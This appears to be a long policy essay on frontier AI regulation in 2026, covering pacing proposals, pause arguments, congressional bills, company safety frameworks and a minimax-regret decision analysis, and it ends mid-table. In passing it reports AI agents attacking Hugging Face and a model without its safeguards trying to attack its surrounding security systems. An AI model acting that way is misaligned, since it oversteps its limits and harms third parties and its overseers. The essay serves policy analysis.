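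In September, a coalition of advocacy groups presented the fourth premise in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI 2026). The signatories included groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They wrote that transparency would "continue to fall short if it is not paired with binding federal standards". But they objected mainly to voluntary transparency, which extends only as far as companies allow, and this objection supports compulsory disclosure at least as well as it supports limits.

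Defenders of transparency laws can also reply that disclosure does restrain companies, because it gives courts evidence and customers a reason to leave. The claim that it doesn't is most convincing when a company honestly reports a danger and wants to go ahead anyway. Under SB 53, such a company may have to rewrite its safety framework and publish a justification, but then it can proceed.

### Aviation as the model, June 2026

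Amodei accepted the conclusion in stages over six months. In June, he compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He used the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, as his model.

The proposal that Anthropic published with the essay would require any model above a compute threshold to be tested for four dangers, from cyberattacks to automated research. A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations could run them under government authorisation and inspection (a "regulatory market"). If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei also wanted to protect companies from arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

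An aviation regulator decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly, but not how quickly manufacturers may design the next one. Amodei likewise didn't ask in June for any control over the speed of AI development, which was a large omission. He thought early government action on AI was already at least a year behind the technology, but he still wrote that policymakers should not get ahead of themselves.

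### Slowing down in three steps, September 2026

By September he wanted to control the speed as well. He had concluded that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, and he proposed three steps.

The first step Amodei proposed was for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would examine both its finished models and how it trains them, and report incidents, like the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones,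 as far as anybody could verify that both sides were complying. He didn't insist on that order, and he said pacing would not mean halting model training.

Amodei did not support a pause in 2023 because he saw little use for the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thought studying them to solve alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, models misbehaved in ways researchers could learn from, and he believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

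This explains his change of mind, but the same reasoning could justify waiting again, because next year's models will be even more instructive. That reasoning supports slowing down now only if next year's models may be too dangerous to learn from safely, which is why his prediction about the botnet matters.

The essay appeared on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Over nine hours that day, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Musk, who owns xAI, supported the call. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) also listed Demis Hassabis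 of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

Endorsing a slower pace doesn't commit a company to much. In October Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might even make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. The draft is a good reason to judge companies by the legislation they lobby for as well as by their chief executives' essays.

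### Five elements for a law, November 2026

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five elements that he thought any effective law should contain:

1. Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
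3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company must admit them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a company must wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one.
5. Pacing: the law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

In June he had asked only for the power to block a model's release. The second element extends that power to models a company is still training or uses only internally. The extension matters if the worst danger comes from AI research, because a company could automate its research with a model it never releases.

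The fourth element deals with a gradual change that is hard to define in law. AI companies have used AI for years for routine work such as writing code to filter data. Full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, is the other extreme. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. To draw a line between the two, he suggests that companies initially wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

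With a waiting period, the regulator doesn't have to judge which research projects are dangerous. Someone would still have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

Amodei also opposed using a federal law to weaken other protections. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness even if it has obeyed the federal rules. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry controls its own regulators or shapes the rules to keep out competitors. Expensive testing could favour large companies, but the tests could still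 be worth having.

Amodei opposed a pause in all three essays. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he said he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

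### Pausing while governments negotiate

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policies, agrees with much of the November outline. Eli Lifland sets out its position in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The group supports risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. It likes waiting periods but wants them longer. It also wants the government to be able to block models, although it expects disputes over these judgements whatever procedure the law sets, because the science of assessing AI risks is still poor.

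One proposal is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

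Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree first about how many years safety requires. Amodei thinks one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk. The group thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and it doubts that researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. It holds this view even after allowing for what it calls the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI.

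Their views on China follow partly from this. If safety requires extra years, the United States can take them alone without falling behind only if its lead over China is at least that long. Amodei thinks the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Stanton would have the United States protect that lead by tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping Chinese developers from using data centres remotely, and guarding its companies' models against theft. It would also crack down on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. The AI Futures Project says the lead is much shorter than the slowdown that safety requires, so it thinks international agreement is probably necessary.

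In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. If so, delaying American development by a year would shorten the country's lead by less than a year. This strengthens both Amodei's case for slowing down at home and the group's case for a pause. The pause carries an extra risk, though, because the United States would give up part of its lead before knowing whether China would agree to anything, and would have to recognise in time if the talks had failed.

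The third disagreement is over whether anyone can make the risk "very small" without such an agreement. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train, test and guard their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Lifland takes him to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so explicitly. Some of this dispute may disappear if Amodei clarifies his position.

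Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't believe that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He adds that Amodei has to be optimistic, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier and getting rivals to copy its safety practices. That is a reason to ask for more evidence than Amodei's confidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

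The two sides also put the burden of proof in different places. Amodei would keep building unless he came to believe that nobody could do it safely. The AI Futures Project would prevent anyone from developing AI that threatens humanity's survival until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Two people could agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about where the burden of proof belongs.

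To pace AI development, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security, while the group prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. With a cap, regulators would not have to decide how safe each model is, which is an advantage if the science of assessing risk is as weak as the group believes. But a cap would restrict harmless research as well as dangerous research.

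### The car in the fog

Häggström thinks even a large reduction in speed would not be enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he repeats a metaphor from his response to the September essay, in which you are driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, knowing that you are near the Grand Canyon but not exactly where the edge is. He says Amodei proposes to slow down to about 50, when "You need to stop the car!" After reading about Anthropic's 14-day wait, Häggström decided that 85 would have been a fairer number than 50. He estimates that even six more generations of models with that wait would delay disaster by less than three months.

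The metaphor depends on the driver not knowing where the edge is, since a driver who could see it could brake in time. In fog, driving slowly only postpones the fall unless the driver uses the extra time to find out more. Amodei thinks developers would do this, because they learn about alignment from the models they build. Häggström's side can reasonably reply that researchers could keep studying existing models during a halt.

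Whether a halt would be enough depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models about much more capable ones. If experiments on the models of 2023 were like studying human psychology in bacteria, experiments on the models of 2026 may prove nearly as uninformative about superintelligence. A halt would then make the world safer while it lasted, but researchers might not learn how to end it safely. Someone as worried as Häggström could reasonably answer that continuing would be worse.

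The car metaphor also leaves out competitors. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or a Chinese company could still destroy the world. Häggström responds with the moral principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, regardless of what others do. He therefore criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt the 60-to-90-day wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same.

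Supporters of this view call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in late 2026, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised his argument. The principle is persuasive about what a company may do with its own models. But its ability to protect the world depends heavily on raising awareness, because a company that stops needs to persuade governments or competitors to follow.

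### What Congress could stop

According to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026), members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills in 2026. Four of the proposals before Congress late in the year would give the government powers over frontier AI itself. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What the government could stop |
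|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | A model that it finds dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | The release of any advanced model that it has not approved |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | An unacceptably dangerous release, and growth in capabilities or research inputs beyond set bounds |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | Superintelligent AI, systems with listed "precursor" traits, and advanced AI development during a pause |

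*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to relying on observation. An earlier version, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The revised bill would let a regulator block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to decide whether a model was too dangerous without a legal standard for how safe it should be.

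Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would reverse the default by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. If the evidence was unclear, the model would stay off the market until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to verify the models, which leaves open what a developer may do with a model before seeking approval.

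The SAFE AI Act covers more of that earlier period. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal use and release, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow, limit the inputs to frontier development, and require meaningful human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The wording about inputs seems broad enough to allow the caps on research compute that the AI Futures Project wants, and the wording about capabilities could cover something like Amodei's fifth element. When she announced the bill's outline, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

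Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make stopping the starting point, as Häggström and the AI Futures Project want. Reason magazine described the bill's provisions in November 2026 and argued in a headline that it would criminalise today's AI. That depends on how broadly the law defines the precursor traits. A narrow list might miss a dangerous system, while a broad one could prohibit products that millions of people already use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that in mid-September senators expected neither this ban nor the other AI bills then under discussion to advance.

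The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections improved the prospects of regulation, since they take control of both houses in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate on AI safety. The SAFE AI Act already has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January.

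## The case for preparing to act and acting on set conditions

A government that waits until it sees a danger to hire experts and draft powers could need years before it can act. Some people therefore want governments to build the ability to intervene now but use it only under conditions set in advance. This position appeals to people who share both Ball's doubts about early rules and Amodei's fear that AI moves faster than legislatures.

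A complete plan of this kind needs an authority that knows enough to act, a restriction it can impose, and a finding or event, named in advance, that triggers the restriction. Most proposals so far have only some of these.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the most detailed argument for preparing. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow, and their essay bears the date 20 April 2026. They start from four premises:

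1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such large consequences for national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
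4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so society can't wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock address readers who already accept the first premise, and don't defend it. The fourth premise makes preparation urgent, because a government that could build a competent regulator in a month could accept the other three and still wait.

Some supporters of preparing to act concede a lot to people who would leave AI to the market. They think, for instance, that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. But almost nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and transformative AI would probably have military uses too. If the state is going to intervene eventually, it is more likely to do so harshly or incompetently if it is unprepared, so even libertarians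 have a reason to want good regulators.

Winter and Bullock also reject the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which would forbid any risky activity until somebody proved it safe. They object that it ignores the harm regulation can do. Some scholars reply that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that authoritarian states would continue the research, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes could be unlimited on both sides. They rely on what they admit is a rough rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. This is the weakest part of their argument, because that record can only include technologies that humanity survived.

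They are no more confident in regulators who try to predict a technology's course. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately.

Their last argument is political. In April they told readers who wanted stricter rules to support preparation anyway, because a treaty against frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. By December members of Congress had proposed powers to block models and even a ban on superintelligence, so the argument is now somewhat weaker, although none of those proposals has passed.

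### What a government would build

The "radical" part is the budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money and effort on preparation, and fund a measure even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They worry instead about hindering innovation, so they choose measures that they think would barely slow companies down.

Many of these measures supply information. Transparency laws require companies to publish information, but companies can safely tell a government agency much more than they can tell the public, so Winter and Bullock also want reporting requirements. The Biden administration proposed such a rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months. They also want audits and federal protection for whistleblowers who report a serious danger, even when nobody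 has broken a law. That protection matters because a company could probably have legally released a model like Claude Mythos without warning.

They also want a larger government testing centre, and antitrust guidance that lets companies share safety information. Governments should publish security standards for AI companies, since no government can control how people use a model once a foreign power has stolen it. They propose a "reserve corps" of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They would keep state AI laws in force until Congress decides what should replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws.

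When rules apply to particular models, Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models are covered and update that definition. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its leading reasoning system.

Critics might say that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic control often conflict, but they think an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something much less democratic, such as a crash programme that takes AI away from private companies. They like Ball's idea of relying heavily on private verifiers, but they argue that somebody has to license the verifiers, and that companies that agree on a standard have no legal power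 over a company that ignores it.

Nearly everything on their list is either observation or the staff and skills to use it. They recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a trigger occurs, as a promising way to keep regulation flexible, but they don't propose a particular trigger. They also deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. A government that adopted the whole list would know a great deal about frontier AI but might still have to pass a law before it could stop a model.

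### A trigger in practice

OpenAI used a trigger on its model Astra in August 2026. The rule came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own procedure for handling dangerous capabilities, and it had five parts:

1. The ability: finding unknown flaws in computer systems and building working attacks on them.
2. The threshold, called "Critical": the model can do this across many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when somebody gives it only a goal.
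3. The restriction: OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it develops the model. At the lower "High" level, it needs sufficient safeguards only before it releases the model.
4. The decision: a Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the process and recommends safeguards.
5. The end: OpenAI may proceed once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage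 of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that let a web page run commands on the computer. OpenAI nevertheless judged the new safeguards good enough to release the model. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

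The trigger changed what OpenAI built and when. It took effect when the company could no longer rule out the danger, more than three weeks before confirming it, which is sensible if tests are slow or unreliable. But OpenAI tested its own model, chose the safeguards and decided when they were good enough. The condition for ending the restriction was also much vaguer than the condition for starting it. The framework describes in some detail what a Critical model can do, but people can disagree about whether a safeguard "sufficiently" minimises a risk. Refusing 91.5% of such requests leaves about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch.

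A trigger also covers only dangers that someone thought to specify. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks that summer mainly because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was an incident rather than a capability threshold.

### Promises that companies can revise

AI companies contributed much to the idea of setting such conditions early, before anyone knows exactly where they belong. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, defended it in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024). He argued that mature risk management for AI could take decades, so it made little sense either to halt AI or to leave it unrestricted until then. He wanted companies to treat safety rules as they treat products, releasing imperfect versions and then improving them. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through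 her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The companies said at the time that their rules were provisional. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative", and Google DeepMind described its 2024 framework as exploratory. The framework listed abilities to test for and stronger protections that might be needed depending on the results. Karnofsky suggested that critics worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revised their rules. He acknowledged that governments can't revise laws as easily, and suggested that they start with guidance for courts, institutes with limited powers, and laws requiring companies to publish their own practices.

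Companies have since revised their rules, but revision can weaken a rule as easily as improve it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its ability to comply with its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, rules for risk reports and their external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In April a further revision let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

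Anthropic now offers more outside scrutiny and a weaker promise to stop, which moves it some way from intervention towards observation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A critic in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the original promise was unconditional, and that making it depend on other companies was a massive change. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word.

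OpenAI's promise has a similar condition. When the company updated its framework in April 2025, it said it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

These promises therefore depend on what a company's own model can do and what its competitors are doing, so they are least reliable during a close race, which is probably when they matter most. But a written promise is a poor guide to what a company will do. OpenAI delayed Astra under a framework that would have allowed it not to, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model, nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

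### "Pacing the Frontier"

If competition is what breaks these promises, companies need a way to slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies ask the American government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

They argue that society may need "the option to buy time" if automating AI research speeds up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Companies believe they may be close to automating that research, and nobody can predict exactly how much faster progress would become. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down don't yet exist.

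ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported the statement as a call for the government to slow AI development. The employees had asked only for the tools to do so, without which an order to slow down would be hard to enforce. The narrower request probably also attracted people who disagree about whether it is time to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world must coordinate to slow "a deadly race". Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence warned that the measures would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

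The request described in Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, had 1,134 signatories at its launch and 1,386 by 19 September. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wanted tools to pace AI "before we need them". Amodei also signed, and less than seven weeks later he asked for AI development to be slowed.

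One of the missing tools is a shared measure of how fast AI is advancing, since companies can't agree to slow down if they can't tell whether anyone has. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes one. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and also signed the statement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, …, p<sub>N</sub> to the N successive words or word fragments that actually occur, its perplexity is

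(p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. OpenAI published its internal measurements, even though they help competitors judge its progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone. The commentator's reason was that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. OpenAI's proposal applies to the model just after it has learned to predict text, so it could miss abilities that a company adds later through reinforcement learning, just as SB 1047's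 threshold would have missed o1-mini.

The employees didn't say what should trigger a slowdown, but OpenAI's leaders have since moved closer to doing so. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* on 30 November that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, and to require safeguards before each step up. That would amount to a series of triggers for every company in the agreement.

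### Can a condition hold when it becomes costly?

Developers can easily promise to stop at a threshold that is still far away. Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest evidence that a developer may loosen such a promise as the threshold approaches, and OpenAI has also been rewriting its rules under pressure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising its framework just as its models approached or reached the highest thresholds. OpenAI's announcements so far point towards stricter rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. But the company was still writing the framework that would put this into practice, and it could change its mind again.

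Supporters of legal triggers can reply that a law would remove the companies' main excuse. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for its decision to loosen its policy. A law that bound every American developer would largely address both problems. But it would not bind Chinese developers, so a government worried about Chinese competition could loosen the law for the same reason.

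The flexibility that Winter and Bullock want makes this harder to prevent. An agency that can quickly lower a threshold to catch the next DeepSeek can also quickly raise one that has become inconvenient. A law could let the agency lower a threshold at once but require it to publish its reasons and wait before raising one. Some harmless models would then face restrictions for longer than they should.

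Even if the threshold holds, the people meant to enforce it may have left. The Biden administration's reporting rule never took effect because officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Governments also struggle to hire AI experts when companies can pay many times as much. Winter and Bullock's measures partly reduce this problem because most of them involve regular work. Officials who test each new model and read companies' reports every few months will keep their skills.

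Halting a whole industry is different, since nobody does it regularly. A government might practise on a smaller scale by borrowing from OpenAI's internal monitoring. When that system raises its most serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Regulators could run drills like this with companies to learn whether a stop order would reach the right people and whether those people could obey it.

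The opposite danger is that a government will be too willing to use the capacity it has built. To guard against this, Winter and Bullock rely first on oversight by elected officials. They add that testing models or protecting whistleblowers gives a government little power to abuse, and they suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They left out wider emergency powers because of this danger. In their example, the American government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation, though they admit that a government might need to take the same actions in a real emergency.

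This reply works better for their own proposals than for the wider idea of preparing to act, because somebody eventually has to hold the power to stop a model. A trigger can limit that power. Congress could allow a stop order only after an independent body made a specified finding, and could have the order expire unless that body renewed it. The wording of the finding would matter, because a president could call almost anything "a threat to national security". If the law instead required proof that a model could break into well-defended systems without human help, the developer could ask another tester to check the claim.

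## The regret argument: whether too little intervention is the costlier mistake

Anyone who sets a trigger for restricting AI has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch a real danger. Many people who favour intervention answer by comparing the two possible mistakes. If governments interfere with AI that would have been safe, society loses some benefits or gets them later, but if they leave dangerous AI alone, society may lose everything. Since nobody knows in advance which mistake they are about to make, these people conclude that governments should err towards interfering.

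Much of this argument's appeal is that it doesn't require anyone to think disaster is likely. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a reason to think that too little intervention is a bigger mistake than too much. In a complex system such as a power grid or a financial market, one failure can cause others. When harm spreads like this, delay multiplies it, whereas the downsides of acting early often only add up. Kolt et al. compare AI to a pandemic, in which a lockdown does far more good before the virus has spread widely.

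But their example of early action on AI is a demand for extra safeguards after worrying interim test results, which would be a much smaller burden than halting development. Modest early intervention could be worthwhile even if drastic intervention is not.

### Measuring regret

The American statistician Leonard Savage worked out a precise way to compare such mistakes. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book he first published in 1954, imagined a person who must act without knowing which of several possible states the world is in. For each act and each state, he asked how much better the person could have done by knowing the true state in advance. Decision theorists now call this gap "regret". If L(a, s) is the loss from option a in state s, the regret is

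R(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss that any available option gives in state s

The minimax-regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If every option leads to the same disaster in some state of the world, they all have zero regret there, and that state doesn't affect the choice. So somebody who thinks AI will destroy humanity whatever governments do can't use this rule to argue for a halt.

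Savage disliked the word "regret", partly because it suggests that people will find out how much they lost by choosing wrongly. With AI they may not. Everybody will know if a government does nothing and a catastrophe follows, but if it halts development, nobody can observe what AI would have done. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call this a fundamental source of missing data, which collecting more of the same data cannot fix. Regret in Savage's sense counts both mistakes, whether or not anybody discovers them.

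Minimax regret differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, though people sometimes confuse them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the two rules agree only in special cases. Savage illustrated the difference with a man who owns a ladder that may be defective. If he throws it away and buys another, he loses 1 unit. If he uses it, he gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it breaks. Under maximin, he must throw the ladder away even if tests strongly suggest that it is sound, because he might still be injured. Under minimax regret, throwing away a sound ladder also counts as a mistake, so he can keep it if it passes a good enough test. Similarly, a government that cared only about the worst outcome might halt AI development whatever its evaluators found.

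### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A government can observe AI, pace its development or halt it, and AI is either safe or dangerous. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000. Halting still leads to a loss of 100 if AI is dangerous, because existing models could do some harm.

| Option | Loss if AI is safe | Loss if AI is dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
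|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Pacing | 10 | 400 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| Halting | 40 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If AI is dangerous, the best available result is a loss of 100, so observing has a regret of 1,000 − 100 = 900. If AI is safe, the best result is a loss of 0, so each option's regret equals its loss. Halting has the smallest largest regret, and the rule picks it. (Savage also allowed people to choose by lottery. A lottery with an 88% chance of halting and a 12% chance of pacing would reduce the largest average regret to about 36, but no government is likely to set AI policy that way.)

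The usual alternative is to compare expected losses, which means multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results. If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected losses are:

- Observing: 1,000p
- Pacing: 10(1 − p) + 400p = 10 + 390p
- Halting: 40(1 − p) + 100p = 40 + 60p

Observing is best if the chance of danger is below about 1.6%, pacing is best from there to about 9.1%, and halting is best above that. At 5%, for example, the expected loss is 50 for observing, 29.5 for pacing and 43 for halting, so pacing is best by expected value, while halting is still best by minimax regret.

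These thresholds come from invented losses, but whenever failing to intervene is a much worse mistake than intervening needlessly, even someone who relies entirely on probabilities should intervene at a fairly low chance of danger. A person who thinks AI is quite likely to cause a catastrophe doesn't need the minimax-regret rule to justify a halt. The rule matters more to people who think the chance is small, or who don't believe anyone can estimate it.

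### Adding a careless rival

The example so far assumes that slowing down can't make AI more dangerous. Suppose that in a third possible state, slowing down lets a less careful rival take the lead.

| Option | Loss if slowing helps a careless rival | Regret in that state | Largest regret across all three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Pacing | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Halting | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

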